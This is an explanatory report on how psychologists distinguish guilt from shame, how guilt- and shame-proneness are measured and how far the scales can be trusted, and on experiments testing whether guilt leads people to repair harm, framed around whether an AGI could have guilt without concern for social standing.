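# Guilt and shame: does guilt depend less on social standing, and could an AGI have one without the other?

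## What are guilt and shame, and what is social standing?

Guilt and shame are painful emotions that people feel about their own failings. Psychologists group them with embarrassment and pride as "self-conscious emotions", because feeling them requires some idea of who you are and who you ought to be. Children show something like embarrassment at around 18 to 24 months, when they become self-aware. Guilt and shame come later, possibly by the end of the third year (Tracy and Robins, 2004, *Putting the Self Into Self-Conscious Emotions*). People use the two words almost interchangeably in everyday speech, and psychologists still disagree about how to distinguish them.

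A warehouse worker ignores a warning light on his forklift, and the load slips and breaks a colleague's wrist. That evening he keeps thinking about the moment he ignored the light, her injury and the shifts she will lose. He wants to ring her, tell the supervisor what happened and cover her work. He might instead spend the evening thinking about what sort of person does such a thing and what everyone at work must think of him. He would want to disappear and would dread running into her. Most people would call the first reaction guilt and the second shame.

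In the shame version, the worker thinks about his own worth and other people's opinion of it. That suggests guilt might depend less than shame on a person's standing among others. If it does, the difference could matter for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical machine that could match people across most intellectual work. A designer might want an AGI to repair the harm it causes without also wanting it to care about its own status. Whether guilt and shame can occur separately depends partly on what the words mean, and psychologists and anthropologists have distinguished them in several ways.

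### Public or private

The anthropologist Ruth Benedict used the distinction between guilt and shame to compare whole societies. In *The Chrysanthemum and the Sword* (1946), her book on Japan, she described "shame cultures", where people behave well to avoid being punished or mocked by others, and "guilt cultures", where they behave well out of "an internalized conviction of sin" (reprinted in First Things' *Shame and Guilt*). She classed Japan as a shame culture and the United States as a guilt culture. On this account, shame needs a real or imagined audience and guilt does not. Benedict also thought that a guilty man may feel better after confessing, but that an ashamed man gets no relief from making his fault public, even to a confessor. Cabinet's *Benedict's Shame* quotes her remark that he "need not be troubled" while the matter stays hidden.

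Benedict's contrast fits the worker well if nobody else saw the warning light. The secret troubles him until he tells someone, and telling helps. There is also evidence for the other half of the contrast, which concerns shame. *A Comparison of the Social-Adaptive Perspective and Functionalist Perspective on Guilt* discusses a 2002 study by Smith and colleagues, which found that public exposure was associated more with shame than with guilt, for both moral transgressions and incompetence.

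Miceli and Castelfranchi (2018) point out in *Reconsidering the Differences Between Shame and Guilt* that a person can be ashamed of a fault even when certain that nobody will ever learn of it. They add that a son who falls short of his parents' standards may be afraid of disappointing them without feeling ashamed. They think criticism from others causes shame only in someone who shares the critic's judgement.

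People's recollections also make the contrast between shame and guilt less clear. Penn State's textbook chapter *Negative Self-Conscious Emotions* describes research that coded participants' descriptions of real episodes. Shame and guilt both occurred mostly in company, usually among familiar and close people, while embarrassment occurred among acquaintances or strangers. Tracy and Robins conclude that embarrassment is the only one of the three that always involves a person's public image. Shame is more common in public than guilt is, but this is a difference of degree and can't be used to define them.

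### The person or the act

In *Shame and Guilt in Neurosis* (1971), the psychologist and psychoanalyst Helen Block Lewis placed the difference between guilt and shame inside the person. A guilty person condemns something they did, and an ashamed person condemns themselves. *The Influence of Negative Feedback and Social Rank on Feelings of Shame*, a study of children, illustrates the difference with the sentence "I did that wrong", stressing *that* for guilt and *I* for shame. Lewis traced the confusion between the two to Freud, who put guilt at the centre of the superego, his name for the part of the mind that acts as conscience, and left no place there for shame.

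June Tangney built a long research programme on this idea, and Tangney, Stuewig and Mashek (2007) describe it in *Moral Emotions and Moral Behavior* as the field's dominant basis for distinguishing guilt from shame. It applies easily to the forklift accident. It also offers a reason why guilt might lead to repair more readily than shame does, because an apology can address a bad act but does little for someone who thinks they are a bad person.

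One of the better experiments supporting the view that shame focuses on the self and guilt on behaviour comes from Niedenthal, Tangney and Gavanski (1994). Participants imagined a mishap and then how it could have turned out differently. Some had to change something about themselves ("If only I were a better friend"), others something they had done ("If only I had not flirted with his date"). Those who changed themselves reported more shame and less guilt. Everyone imagined the same mishap, so the difference came from where they directed their attention, although they were reacting to a story and not to something they had really done.

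Guilt about being selfish is harder to classify. Selfishness is a trait, so by Lewis's test the feeling ought to be shame. Defenders of the test say that in such cases guilt has fused with shame. Miceli and Castelfranchi disagree, arguing that a person can reason from "I did something bad" to "I am bad" and still be reproaching themselves for the harm they do. Shame is also a problem for the test, because it need not condemn the whole person. A soldier who is ashamed of running from a battle may still think well of herself as a friend and a parent. Supporters of the self-against-behaviour view concede that most everyday lapses do not warrant a sweeping condemnation of the self, and Miceli and Castelfranchi reasonably ask why shame should then be defined by one.

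### What kind of cause

Tracy and Robins turned Lewis's contrast into a sequence of judgements. An event draws a person's attention to their self-image. They judge that the event matters to who they are or want to be, that it clashes with that self-image, and that something about them caused it. Guilt and shame share these judgements but differ in how the person sees the cause. People feel shame if the cause seems lasting ("stable") and seems to run through the whole person ("global"), and guilt if it seems temporary and confined to one thing. Tracy and Robins present the judgements in order for clarity, but they think people may make them in parallel and often without noticing. In later work they added control as a factor, with people feeling shame over what they cannot help and guilt over what they could have done otherwise.

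The model best fits cases like a failed exam. A student who concludes "I'm a dumb person" feels shame, while one who concludes "I didn't try hard enough" feels guilt. Several studies of achievement support this, finding that people who blame their ability tend to feel shame and people who blame their effort tend to feel guilt.

The evidence is better for shame than for guilt. Tracy and Robins acknowledge that Tangney and colleagues found in 1992 that shame-prone people tended to blame global features of themselves, but did not find the matching link between guilt and specific causes. *Appraisal Antecedents of Shame and Guilt* (2006) reports four studies that tested the model, with results consistent with it. The studies also confirmed that self-blame goes with both emotions, so self-blame alone does not show which one a person is feeling.

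The model does worse with the soldier who ran. If she believes that courage comes with training and resolves to train, she sees the cause as temporary and under her control, so according to the model she should feel guilt. But she may feel shame instead. Miceli and Castelfranchi think that shame requires only that people trace the failing to themselves. Believing that the flaw is permanent adds helplessness, which may cause most of the misery that many researchers attribute to shame.

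### Inadequate or harmful

Miceli and Castelfranchi's own proposal is that ashamed people see themselves as lacking something their ideal self would have, while guilty people see themselves as able to do harm and responsible for it. They compare this to two ways a knife can be bad: it can be too blunt to cut, like the ashamed person, or so sharp that it will hurt somebody, like the guilty one. To see themselves as responsible, people must believe that they caused the harm and either meant it or could have prevented it.

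This explains why people can be ashamed of their looks or of a disability without feeling guilty about it, unless they believe they could have improved matters and did not bother. It also explains why guilt can fade in someone who still accepts that they caused an accident but no longer thinks they could have stopped it. Therapists who treat unwarranted guilt often work on the person's belief that they could have stopped what happened. The same explanation covers the soldier, who feels guilt if she dwells on her responsibility for deserting, and shame if she compares herself with the brave soldier she had hoped to be.

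Guilt with no victim is a problem for accounts that tie guilt to harm. *A cognitive model of moral and nonmoral self-criticism* (2026) separates "altruistic" guilt, about hurting or neglecting someone, from "deontological" guilt, about breaking a rule one holds, even when nobody suffered. Breaking a diet is among the most common things people say they feel guilty about. Miceli and Castelfranchi can account for the dieter's guilt because they count breaking a norm as a kind of harm, but then "harmful" means little more than "wrong". The feeling of a dieter who has fallen short of the person they wanted to be also seems close to their own description of shame.

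Survivor guilt is also hard for the proposal to explain. People who live through a disaster often call their guilt illogical but still feel responsible. Miceli and Castelfranchi answer that hindsight makes survivors exaggerate what they could have done, or that survivors blame themselves for being glad to be alive while others grieve. Both explanations are plausible, but the theory is difficult to prove wrong because its defenders can always suggest another hidden responsibility.

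Miceli and Castelfranchi tie shame to a gap between the actual self and the *ideal* self, and guilt to a gap between the actual self and the *ought* self, the person one has a duty to be. They adapt this from a theory that the psychologist E. Tory Higgins published in 1987. Tracy and Robins cite a 1998 test by Tangney and colleagues that counts against this part of the account, because both gaps were associated with a tendency to shame and neither with a tendency to guilt. Miceli and Castelfranchi could reply that they doubt the usual questionnaire captures the feeling of guilt at all, and think it mostly measures a readiness to make amends.

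No single criterion gets every case right, but they can be combined into workable definitions. Guilt is distress at having done wrong or harmed someone, with attention on the act and its effects. Shame is distress at being, or being seen as, a defective or lesser person. The definition of guilt includes wrongdoing as well as harm so that it covers cases like the dieter's. The definition of shame includes "being" as well as "being seen as" because people can feel shame in private, though exposure makes it more likely.

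### Mixed feelings and lasting tendencies

These definitions separate guilt from shame, but *The Moralizing Effect*, a 2023 study of how such feelings relate to moral judgement, notes that the two tend to occur together and that lay people do not keep the words apart. Miceli and Castelfranchi suspect that people who seem to feel both at once are often alternating rapidly between them. The worker thinks of his colleague's wrist, then of his own carelessness as a flaw in his character, then of the wrist again, and his emotion changes as his attention moves. Asking him that evening whether he felt guilty would therefore tell a researcher rather little about which emotion he had felt.

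Feeling guilt or shame on one occasion also differs from having a lasting tendency to feel it. Burgstedt and Hosser (2026), in *When style meets strategy*, describe shame-proneness and guilt-proneness as relatively stable tendencies to react to one's perceived transgressions with shame or guilt. A guilt-prone person may feel no guilt after a particular lapse, and someone who isn't prone to shame may still feel it intensely on rare occasions.

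Sheikh and Janoff-Bulman (2010), in *The “Shoulds” and “Should Nots” of Moral Emotions*, studied both people's tendency to feel guilt and shame and the momentary feelings themselves. They hypothesised that shame follows from doing what one should not do, and guilt from failing to do what one should. In one study, 120 undergraduates answered a questionnaire about imagined mishaps. Their scores for shame-proneness and guilt-proneness correlated at .52, so each score accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in the other. In another study, priming people to think about prohibitions raised shame, and priming them to think about duties raised guilt. The hypothesis works poorly as a definition, since lying breaks a prohibition and commonly makes people feel guilty, while failing to return a favour neglects a duty and can make them ashamed. Studying the tendency and the feeling separately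 is still useful, because much of shame's bad reputation, including its link to depression, comes from studies of shame-prone people. Miceli and Castelfranchi warn that these findings may not apply to a passing episode of shame in someone who is not shame-prone.

### Three kinds of standing

Like "guilt", "social standing" covers several things that usually occur together. Rank is a person's position above or below others in a hierarchy. Reputation is what people in general believe about them. Acceptance is the willingness of particular partners, such as a friend, a spouse or a workmate, to go on dealing with them. The forklift driver could lose any one of these and keep the rest. The company might demote him while his friends still accept him. The story might spread through the warehouse and ruin his reputation without affecting his rank. Or the accident might go unreported, leaving his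 rank and reputation intact, but the woman with the broken wrist might never speak to him again.

Guilt and shame seem to differ most in how they relate to rank. Many evolutionary accounts treat shame as a response to hierarchy. *A Comparison of the Social-Adaptive Perspective and Functionalist Perspective on Guilt* sets out a version in which people feel shame when they accept a higher-status person's low opinion of them, and react with either angry defence or deference. Tracy and Robins draw on similar work, in which shame evolved for appeasement and guilt evolved to encourage communal relationships, where people look after one another. If that is right, guilt does not require a hierarchy. People can feel guilty towards their equals, and a manager can feel guilty towards a trainee who has no power over her. It would then at least be coherent to want an AGI that has guilt but no interest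 in rank.

The answer is less clear for reputation. Benedict's guilty man damages his reputation by confessing to something nobody knew about, so his motive is not simply concern for reputation. But people who confess often earn credit for honesty, and a person may know this while sincerely feeling guilty. How people behave when no one could find out is better evidence here than what they say about their feelings.

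Acceptance is harder to separate from guilt. The evolutionary psychologist Sznycer (2019) proposes that shame evolved to limit devaluation, meaning a drop in how much others value a person and so in how well they treat them. Guilt, in his account, evolved to remedy occasions when someone "put insufficient weight on the welfare of a valuable other". Guilt therefore concerns how much a person valued someone else, but the word "valuable" implies that the relationship matters to that person too. The worker's guilt may be stronger because he likes this colleague and wants her to go on liking him, and his apology may be an attempt to keep her as much as to help her. If guilt in humans grew out of the need to hold on to particular partners, then designing an AGI without any concern for being accepted might also remove its urge to make amends, or at least make it much weaker.

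## How are guilt-proneness and shame-proneness measured, and how far can the scales be trusted?

Much of the evidence about what guilt and shame lead people to do comes from questionnaires. Researchers score each person separately for guilt-proneness and shame-proneness, then look at what correlates with each score, such as empathy, anger or arrests. Asking people how often they feel guilty works badly. Westerners, at least, tend to avoid the word "shame" and say "guilt" for both emotions, according to Tangney, Youman and Stuewig in *Proneness to Shame and Proneness to Guilt*. Guilt also has no distinctive facial expression for observers to look for. Researchers therefore ask about the two emotions indirectly, and scales labeled "guilt" can give very different pictures of a guilt-prone person.

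### Three questionnaires

The Test of Self-Conscious Affect (TOSCA), published by Tangney and two colleagues in 1989, is one of the most widely used scales. It describes everyday mishaps without mentioning guilt or shame. In one, respondents imagine making a mistake at work and learning that a colleague has taken the blame. They rate how likely they would be to keep quiet and avoid the colleague, which counts towards shame, and how likely they would be to feel unhappy and want to put things right, which counts towards guilt. Because they rate both reactions, they can score high on both. Other answers measure detachment and externalisation of blame, the habit of blaming other people or circumstances for one's own failings.

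The *Guilt and Shame Proneness Scale (GASP)* (Cohen, Wolf and colleagues, 2011) scores what people feel separately from what they do about it. It has 16 items, four for each of its four subscales, and respondents rate how likely they would be to react in the way each item describes. One guilt subscale covers feeling bad about an act (thinking you behaved pathetically after spilling red wine on a colleague's new carpet and hiding the stain under a chair). The other covers what Cohen and colleagues call repair (trying harder to keep secrets after letting slip a friend's). One shame subscale covers thinking badly of yourself (feeling incompetent after your boss blames you for a lost contract), and the other covers withdrawal (pretending to be ill and leaving work after a public telling-off).

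Splitting the scores like this lets a researcher check whether the feeling or the repair accounts for a result. But the GASP cannot test whether guilt depends less than shame on an audience, because Cohen and colleagues built Ruth Benedict's contrast between private guilt and public shame into the situations. In all eight guilt items the lapse stays private or goes unnoticed, and in all eight shame items somebody else knows about the failing or is about to see it. An earlier study by the same group, *Shame Proneness and Guilt Proneness*, separated the emotion from the setting by rewriting items so that people imagined transgressing either in public or in private and then rated both sorts of reaction. The GASP's repair items also involve less repair than their name suggests, since they describe resolving to do better, for instance by attending school more responsibly or thinking before speaking,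 and never confessing, apologising or compensating anyone.

The Personal Feelings Questionnaire, or PFQ-2, is a checklist of 16 feelings. Respondents rate how often they have each one, with no situation attached. The guilt items include regret, remorse and worry about hurting someone, and the shame items include feeling laughable or disgusting to other people. In *The Personal Feelings Questionnaire (PFQ-2)*, Harder and Zalma (1990) found that two of the ten shame items, on self-consciousness and humiliation, grouped with the guilt items. Tangney and colleagues say that guilt and shame scores from checklists typically correlate in the .70s, so neither is likely to predict much that the other does not. They also object that filling in a checklist is a shame-like exercise, because it asks for a sweeping judgement of yourself.

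People answer all these scales fairly consistently. The usual index of agreement between a scale's items, which has a maximum of 1, ranges from .71 to .86 for checklists and from .61 to .83 for scenario scales. When people retake the TOSCA three to five weeks later, their shame scores correlate at .85 with the earlier ones and their guilt scores at .74, according to *Efficacy of the REACH Forgiveness Intervention in Indian College Students*, a trial of a forgiveness programme. The scales therefore measure something stable, and most of the argument is about whatever that is.

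### Shame-free guilt

Guilt and shame scores tend to rise together, so Tangney and colleagues often report results for shame-free guilt, the part of a guilt score left after they remove its statistical overlap with shame.

Suppose guilt is uncorrelated with aggression, shame correlates with aggression at 0.3, and guilt correlates with shame at 0.5. People whose guilt scores are one standard deviation (the usual unit of spread) above average will, on average, have shame scores half a standard deviation above average. From their shame alone, you would expect their aggression to be 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 standard deviations above average. But because guilt is uncorrelated with aggression, their aggression is average, 0.15 below that prediction. Dividing this shortfall by √((1 − 0.5²)(1 − 0.3²)), which is about 0.83, gives a partial correlation between guilt and aggression of about −0.18.

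This means that among people with the same shame score, the more guilt-prone are slightly less aggressive. Guilt accounts for about 3% of the variation in aggression that shame leaves unexplained. When shame is not held constant, guilt-prone people in this example are exactly as aggressive as other people. These correlations don't show that guilt restrains anyone. Even if they did reflect causes, a programme that made people more prone to both guilt and shame, in the usual proportions, would not change how aggressive they are.

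Published results change in the same way. Tangney and colleagues describe a study in which parental rejection correlated at .15 with shame-proneness and −.09 with guilt-proneness. After the researchers removed the overlap, the figures became .27 and −.24. (They used the semi-partial correlation, a close relative of the partial one. In the aggression example it would be −0.17.)

The size of a shame-free correlation also depends on how strongly the guilt and shame scales correlate. The table varies only that correlation, using values that Tangney and colleagues report for real scales, and keeps the made-up correlations with aggression at 0 for guilt and 0.3 for shame.

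| Correlation of guilt with shame | Scale and group | Guilt with aggression, shame held constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | TOSCA for inmates | −0.06 |
| 0.42 | TOSCA-3, the current adult version | −0.15 |
| 0.60 | TOSCA for children | −0.24 |
| 0.73 | PFQ-2, one sample of adults | −0.34 |

The scale with the most impressive figure is the worst at distinguishing guilt from shame. Estimates also become unstable when two scores overlap this much, so Cohen and colleagues advise against putting all four GASP subscales into one analysis.

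Dempsey (2017), in *A Comparison of the Social-Adaptive Perspective and Functionalist Perspective*, notes that many researchers reject the whole technique of removing what guilt and shame scores share. A good reason for doubt is that guilt and shame both hurt, so the technique may remove much of the distress and leave mainly the wish to put things right. The resulting "shame-free guilt" is also calculated from the scores of people who mostly have some of each, so it isn't evidence that guilt can exist without shame.

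### Is repair built into the guilt score?

Another TOSCA item asks people to imagine making fun of a friend who isn't there. The guilt answer is that they would apologise and talk about the friend's good points. If a researcher finds that guilt-prone people say they are more willing to apologise, the finding is partly circular, because saying they would apologise helped raise their guilt scores.

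Luyten, Fontaine and Corveleyn (2002), in *Does the Test of Self-Conscious Affect (TOSCA) measure maladaptive aspects of guilt*, sorted the answers by content. By their count, which Dempsey reports, five guilt answers describe a tendency to repair, five describe remorse or regret, two mix bad feelings with repair, and the rest each describe something different. The repair answers were most strongly tied to the overall guilt score. The shame answers are almost all about low self-esteem or wanting to hide. Luyten and colleagues concluded that the scale mainly measures mild guilt. It therefore somewhat favours the conclusion that guilt is healthy and shame is not.

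Tamara Ferguson and Susan Crowley tested this by adding a further guilt answer to each scenario, such as bending over backwards for months to make up for the lapse. These answers are still about the act and the harm. But according to Dempsey, people who endorsed them tended to be more anxious and depressed, while the standard guilt score was not linked to either. So guilt as the TOSCA measures it looks healthy partly because the test leaves out the kind of guilt that people cannot let go of.

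Ferguson and Nancy Eisenberg had asked whether the scale measures emotion at all. Tangney and colleagues reply that only 4 of the 16 guilt answers on the TOSCA-3 describe behaviour, and that the others describe thoughts and feelings. That seems a fair answer to the charge that the scale contains no emotion. It is a weaker answer to the charge of circularity, because they count feeling "eager to correct the situation" as a feeling, and it is also a wish to make amends. They concede that the version for inmates relies heavily on behaviour, and say they are revising it.

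Critics also cite the finding that TOSCA guilt scores barely correlate with how often people feel guilty. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who would feel terrible about hurting someone may take care not to, and so seldom feel guilty. *Uncovering the Affective Core of Conscientiousness* (2012), which includes a meta-analysis, reports that conscientious people experience less guilt than others but are more guilt-prone, which fits this explanation. A fair test has to ask people how they feel after they have done something wrong.

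*What do the TOSCA guilt and shame scales really measure* (Giner-Sorolla, Piazza and Espinosa, 2011) describes two experiments with students. In the first, students rated a Black, Muslim or lesbian candidate for a teaching job and then received a bogus score showing "subtle, almost overt prejudice". A control group skipped this part. Everyone reported their current feelings, and then a different experimenter in another room asked them to divide £200,000 of a charity's money among various groups and answer questions about prejudice. They completed the TOSCA last. The second experiment used only a Black candidate and a control group.

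The students who had supposedly shown prejudice against a Black or Muslim candidate felt guiltier than the others. Among them, those with higher TOSCA guilt scores gave more money to the minority groups and expressed less prejudice afterwards. But the guilt score had almost no relation to how guilty they felt (a partial correlation of .03). Higher TOSCA shame scores went with more self-critical feelings in the first experiment, but not with giving more in either experiment. The pattern in the second experiment was similar but weaker, and the link between guilt scores and money fell just short of statistical significance.

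One measure of feeling in the first experiment used the TOSCA's distinction between condemning an act and condemning oneself, so the usual explanation, that people confuse the words "guilt" and "shame", does not help much here. The experiments do have other weaknesses. With about 40 students in each prejudice group, they could easily have missed a modest link between guilt scores and guilty feelings. Giner-Sorolla and colleagues decided to count the lesbian-candidate group as a control only after seeing that its members felt no particular guilt. The students were also not giving away their own money, so generosity cost them nothing.

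In these results, the TOSCA's guilt score predicted something people did, so it captures more than a flattering self-description. But if guilt is distress at having done wrong, the score seems mostly to measure something close to guilt, a readiness to make amends. Someone designing an AGI might care more about that readiness than about the distress, but the experiments do not show that people could have the readiness if they had never felt the distress.

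The TOSCA also makes it easy to look good. Dempsey worries that nearly everyone picks the guilt answers, because most of the scenarios plainly involve harming someone. The scores in the two experiments support this, with students averaging between 4.1 and 4.3 on a five-point scale for guilt and a little over 3 for shame. Such high guilt scores make it hard to tell a very guilt-prone person from an ordinary one, and anyone who wants to seem decent can see which answer to give. In *GP-5 Scale*, Cohen describes a five-item guilt-proneness scale that takes four of its items from the GASP. She and her colleagues have given it to applicants for law enforcement jobs, who have an obvious motive to give the decent answer.

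### One word for two traits

Tignor and Colvin (2017), in *The Interpersonal Adaptiveness of Dispositional Guilt and Shame*, pooled studies of how guilt-proneness and shame-proneness relate to a general inclination to help and care for others. Guilt correlated with this inclination at .13 on average across 63 results, and shame correlated at −.05 across 47, which could be chance. Removing the overlap between guilt and shame made both links stronger. The kind of questionnaire made a significant difference only for guilt, where scenario scales gave stronger links than checklists. According to Dempsey, the checklists showed no link.

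The overall correlation of .13 is modest, accounting for less than 2% of the variation between people. The difference between types of questionnaire matters more. Stefanie Tignor followed it up by giving the same participants both types, as Alex Danvers reported for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Guilt scores from checklists correlated with depression, low self-esteem and more bad feelings from day to day. Guilt scores from scenarios correlated with agreeableness, concern for others and more everyday kindness, such as volunteering or looking after a friend. The traits that correlated with one type of score did not correlate strongly with the other.

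Studies of depression show a similar split. Kim, Thibodeau and Jorgensen (2011), in *Shame, guilt, and depressive symptoms*, combined 108 studies with more than 22,000 participants and found that depressive symptoms correlated at .43 with shame and .28 with guilt. Dempsey adds that when Kim and colleagues separated TOSCA-style guilt from more pathological forms, the pathological forms were linked to depressive symptoms about as strongly as shame was.

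Psychologists disagree about whether the guilt scales have anything in common. The GASP's developers gave participants five questionnaires and found that all the guilt scores clustered together, as did all the shame scores. Ferguson and Crowley found that TOSCA guilt shared nothing with other common measures of guilt after they controlled for question format. These analyses may differ because the researchers compared different scales. It seems unsafe to combine checklist and TOSCA results as though both measured the same trait.

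Ideally, a scale would measure how much distress people feel when they have really harmed someone, but neither type quite does. The PFQ-2 measures how often people feel guilty, so a kind person who rarely does wrong may score low while someone who feels guilty about everything scores high. The TOSCA asks how people would react to doing wrong, but many of its answers are about putting things right. The GASP's four items on feeling bad about one's behaviour probably come closest, although people only imagine the offence.

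### Evidence that does not depend on the wording

The objection most weakens studies in which people complete both the TOSCA and a questionnaire about apologising or taking responsibility. It applies less clearly to the TOSCA's own results on blame. Guilt-prone people score low on externalisation of blame, but a respondent who has just agreed that they would want to fix a mistake is unlikely to add that it was someone else's fault. The link between shame and blaming others is more interesting, because nothing in the shame answers would lead you to expect it.

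One way to check self-reports is to compare them with reports from other people. For *Shame, guilt, and personality judgment*, Abe collected personality ratings from participants and their peers. The participants' ratings of themselves supported the usual view that shame-proneness goes with more troubled patterns than guilt-proneness does, but their peers' ratings did not. Some of the apparent difference between guilt-prone and shame-prone people may therefore lie in how they see themselves.

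Observing behavior is a better test still. Guilt scores predicted how Giner-Sorolla's students divided money, although no item on the questionnaire is about dividing money. But the scores may reflect a readiness to repair harm, with little feeling of guilt.

Experiments that make people feel guilty avoid that problem because they need no score for guilt-proneness. The researcher provokes guilt in some participants but not others and compares what the two groups do next, as in the laboratory work on whether guilty people compensate their victims. Researchers have to check that participants felt guilt, and not just a bad mood or shame. Piazza and Giner-Sorolla (2011), in *Self-report scale for differentiating state experiences of guilt and shame*, advise leaving out questions about what people feel like doing when the study is about real behaviour, since being asked may push them into doing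 it. Studies of passing episodes can also contradict the trait scales. Leach and Cidam (2015), in *When is shame linked to constructive approach orientation*, found that when a failure could be repaired, shame had much the same positive link as guilt to constructive responses.

Official records, such as the rearrest records in the prison studies, are among the most independent checks on the questionnaire, because choosing the considerate answer doesn't change a person's record. But records miss undetected offences, and a link between guilt scores and reoffending would not show whether guilty feelings or a readiness to make amends had kept people from reoffending.

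## Does guilt lead people to repair harm and care about the victim?

A guilty person who makes up for the harm might be doing it for the victim's sake, to get rid of the feeling, or to keep the victim's goodwill. Psychologists call making up for harm reparation, which includes confessing, apologising and paying compensation. Surveys can show that guilt-prone people describe themselves as kind, but experiments test the question more directly, because researchers can give people a reason to feel guilty and then a chance to make up for what they did.

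### Guilt-proneness, empathy and helping

Torstveit, Sütterlin and Lugo (2016), in *Empathy, Guilt Proneness, and Gender*, measured guilt-proneness, empathy and helping in one online survey of more than 560 people. They scored guilt-proneness only from the GASP's items on feeling bad about a private lapse, such as telling lies that nobody discovers. This keeps the wish to make amends out of the guilt score, and so avoids most of the circularity in the TOSCA. They measured helping by asking how often people had done things like giving blood or offering a stranger their seat on a bus.

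Torstveit and colleagues found that guilt-proneness correlated at .27 with empathy and at .21 with self-reported helping, and that empathy correlated at .24 with helping. Empathy alone accounted for about 6% of the differences in how much people said they helped, and adding guilt-proneness raised this to 8%. Guilt-prone people therefore reported helping slightly more than their empathy would predict. The researchers concluded that guilt-proneness added to the prediction for women but not for men, which seems doubtful. After they allowed for empathy, the link between guilt-proneness and helping was a little stronger among men (.19) than among women (.14). The link among men narrowly missed statistical significance, probably because fewer than a third of the participants were men.

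These are all self-reports, so anyone who wanted to look good could claim both to feel terrible about secret lies and to give blood. Torstveit and colleagues included a short scale to detect people who give flattering answers about themselves, but it was too unreliable in their sample to use.

It is also unclear whether guilt or empathy comes first. Piretti, Pappaianni and colleagues (2023), in *The Neural Signatures of Shame, Embarrassment, and Guilt*, note that guilt may make people more attentive to how others feel, but that people may also need to take someone else's perspective before they can feel guilty. The forklift driver could hardly feel guilty about his colleague's wrist without some idea of what the injury means to her. If empathy comes first, it may explain some of the repair and concern for victims that researchers attribute to guilt.

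Reports from other people are a partial check on self-reports. Hendriks, Muris and colleagues (2022), in *Childhood Disorder*, studied 159 children and adolescents aged 8 to 17, including 30 patients at a mental health clinic. Those who described themselves as more guilt-prone had somewhat fewer problems such as aggression and rule-breaking. Their parents' ratings showed the same pattern, but more weakly. Scores on a reaction-time test meant to detect guilt without asking about it had no significant link with any kind of problem.

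Cohen and colleagues also surveyed employed adults and found that the more guilt-prone reported fewer acts that harmed their employer or the people they worked with, even after controlling for other known predictors such as age and conflict at work. They later followed employees for three months and also asked co-workers what they had observed. Employees with what the researchers called high moral character did less harm and helped more, according to both their own reports and their co-workers'. But moral character included other traits besides guilt-proneness, such as honesty and self-control, so the co-workers' reports do not show how much guilt contributed.

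### Giving up time or money

Torstveit and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people could do a tedious task to help a charity. The more guilt-prone participants spent longer on it.

*Moral emotions and partnership* (2013) reports an experiment in which people played a game where one partner could take advantage of the other (moral hazard). Guilt scores predicted how well people treated their partners, even after accounting for any promises they had made and what they thought their partners expected. This prediction came from the part of the score that measures how harshly people judge their own transgressions. That makes the result a useful addition to the prejudice experiments by Giner-Sorolla and colleagues, where guilt scores seemed to reflect more of a readiness to make amends.

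The largest of these experiments is about harm that has not happened yet. In *Guilt drives prosociality across 20 countries*, Molho, Soraperra and colleagues (2025) asked 7,978 people to choose between two allocations of real money, one that favoured themselves and one that was kinder to a stranger, who had no say. Some participants chose in private, knowing exactly how each option would affect the stranger. Others could find this out for free or choose without looking. A third group had full information and knew that the researchers would publish their choices online for all participants to see.

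People made fewer kind choices when they could avoid finding out about the consequences. Guilt-prone people responded most to full information. Across countries, publishing the choices had almost no effect, even among shame-prone people. If people behaved well mainly to protect their reputations, publication should have made them kinder.

However, the audience were anonymous strangers who could do nothing with what they learned. Molho notes in a summary of the study, *Wilfully ignoring inconvenient information decreases prosociality across diverse cultures*, that people who can track someone's reputation and act on it might have a much stronger effect. Guilt is also an inferred explanation for the effect of information, since some people may have skipped the information out of laziness and would have chosen kindly if they had read it. The link with guilt-proneness makes guilt more plausible,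 but the questionnaire measured guilt relative to shame, so a high scorer might feel little shame and an ordinary amount of guilt.

### Making people feel guilty

Guilt-prone people may differ from others in many ways, so researchers have to study episodes of guilt to learn what guilt itself does. In *The effects of feelings of guilt on the behaviour of uncooperative individuals* (2003), Timothy Ketelaar and Wing Tung Au studied how guilt after one round of a game affected behaviour in the next. One game was a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. Between rounds, some players recalled a time when they had felt guilty. Among players who had been uncooperative, those who then felt guilty cooperated more in the next round.

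The other game was an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. People who made a selfish offer and felt guilty about it were more generous when they played again a week later. Ketelaar and Au recorded guilt that arose on its own, so the guilty players may have been nicer people who had made an uncharacteristic offer. The first experiment does not have that problem, but the players' guilt came from a memory unrelated to the game, so their extra cooperation did not make up for what they felt guilty about.

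Ketelaar and Au suggest that uncooperative players take the bad feeling as a sign that selfishness will hurt them later. This self-interested reason to cooperate makes sense in a repeated game, where a partner can retaliate. Their results show that guilt can change behaviour, but not that guilty players cared about their partners.

*Guilty repair sustains cooperation, angry retaliation destroys it* describes a similar pattern in a repeated game about sharing electricity at home. Guilt led people back to cooperation, while anger led to retaliation and more defection. The researchers argue that cooperation lasts only if guilty repair outweighs angry retaliation. The game did not distinguish concern for the other players from a wish to preserve an arrangement that also benefited the guilty player.

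### A game with electric shocks

Few experiments before Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had directly compared what guilt and shame lead people to do, and those relied on memories or imagined scenes. People remembering guilt are usually thinking about different events from people remembering shame, and the events might explain any difference in what they do next. In *Human neurocomputational mechanisms of guilt-driven and shame-driven altruistic behavior*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by having people rate both emotions for the same mishaps.

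The researchers recruited 49 students in Beijing and had usable data from 42. Each student first met three other players, who were actors, then went to a separate room and received electric shocks on the wrist at four strengths to learn what they felt like. The researchers told the student about a fifth player, the "receiver", who did not exist. In each round, the student and the three others saw a picture of dots for a second and a half and judged whether there were more or fewer than 20. The student was told that the receiver would get a shock if anyone got it wrong. There were always exactly 20 dots, so the researchers could announce whatever result they liked.

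The students played 112 rounds in a brain scanner, and in 64 of them they learned that they had made a mistake. The researchers varied harm through the strength of the shock, from level 1 to level 4. They varied responsibility through the number of other players who had also been wrong, from three (lowest) to none (highest). After each result, the student divided 10 tokens, worth half a yuan each, between themselves and the receiver. Five rounds, picked at random at the end, would supposedly count for real. After the game, the students saw the 16 combinations of harm and responsibility again and rated from 0 to 10 how guilty and how ashamed they had felt about each.

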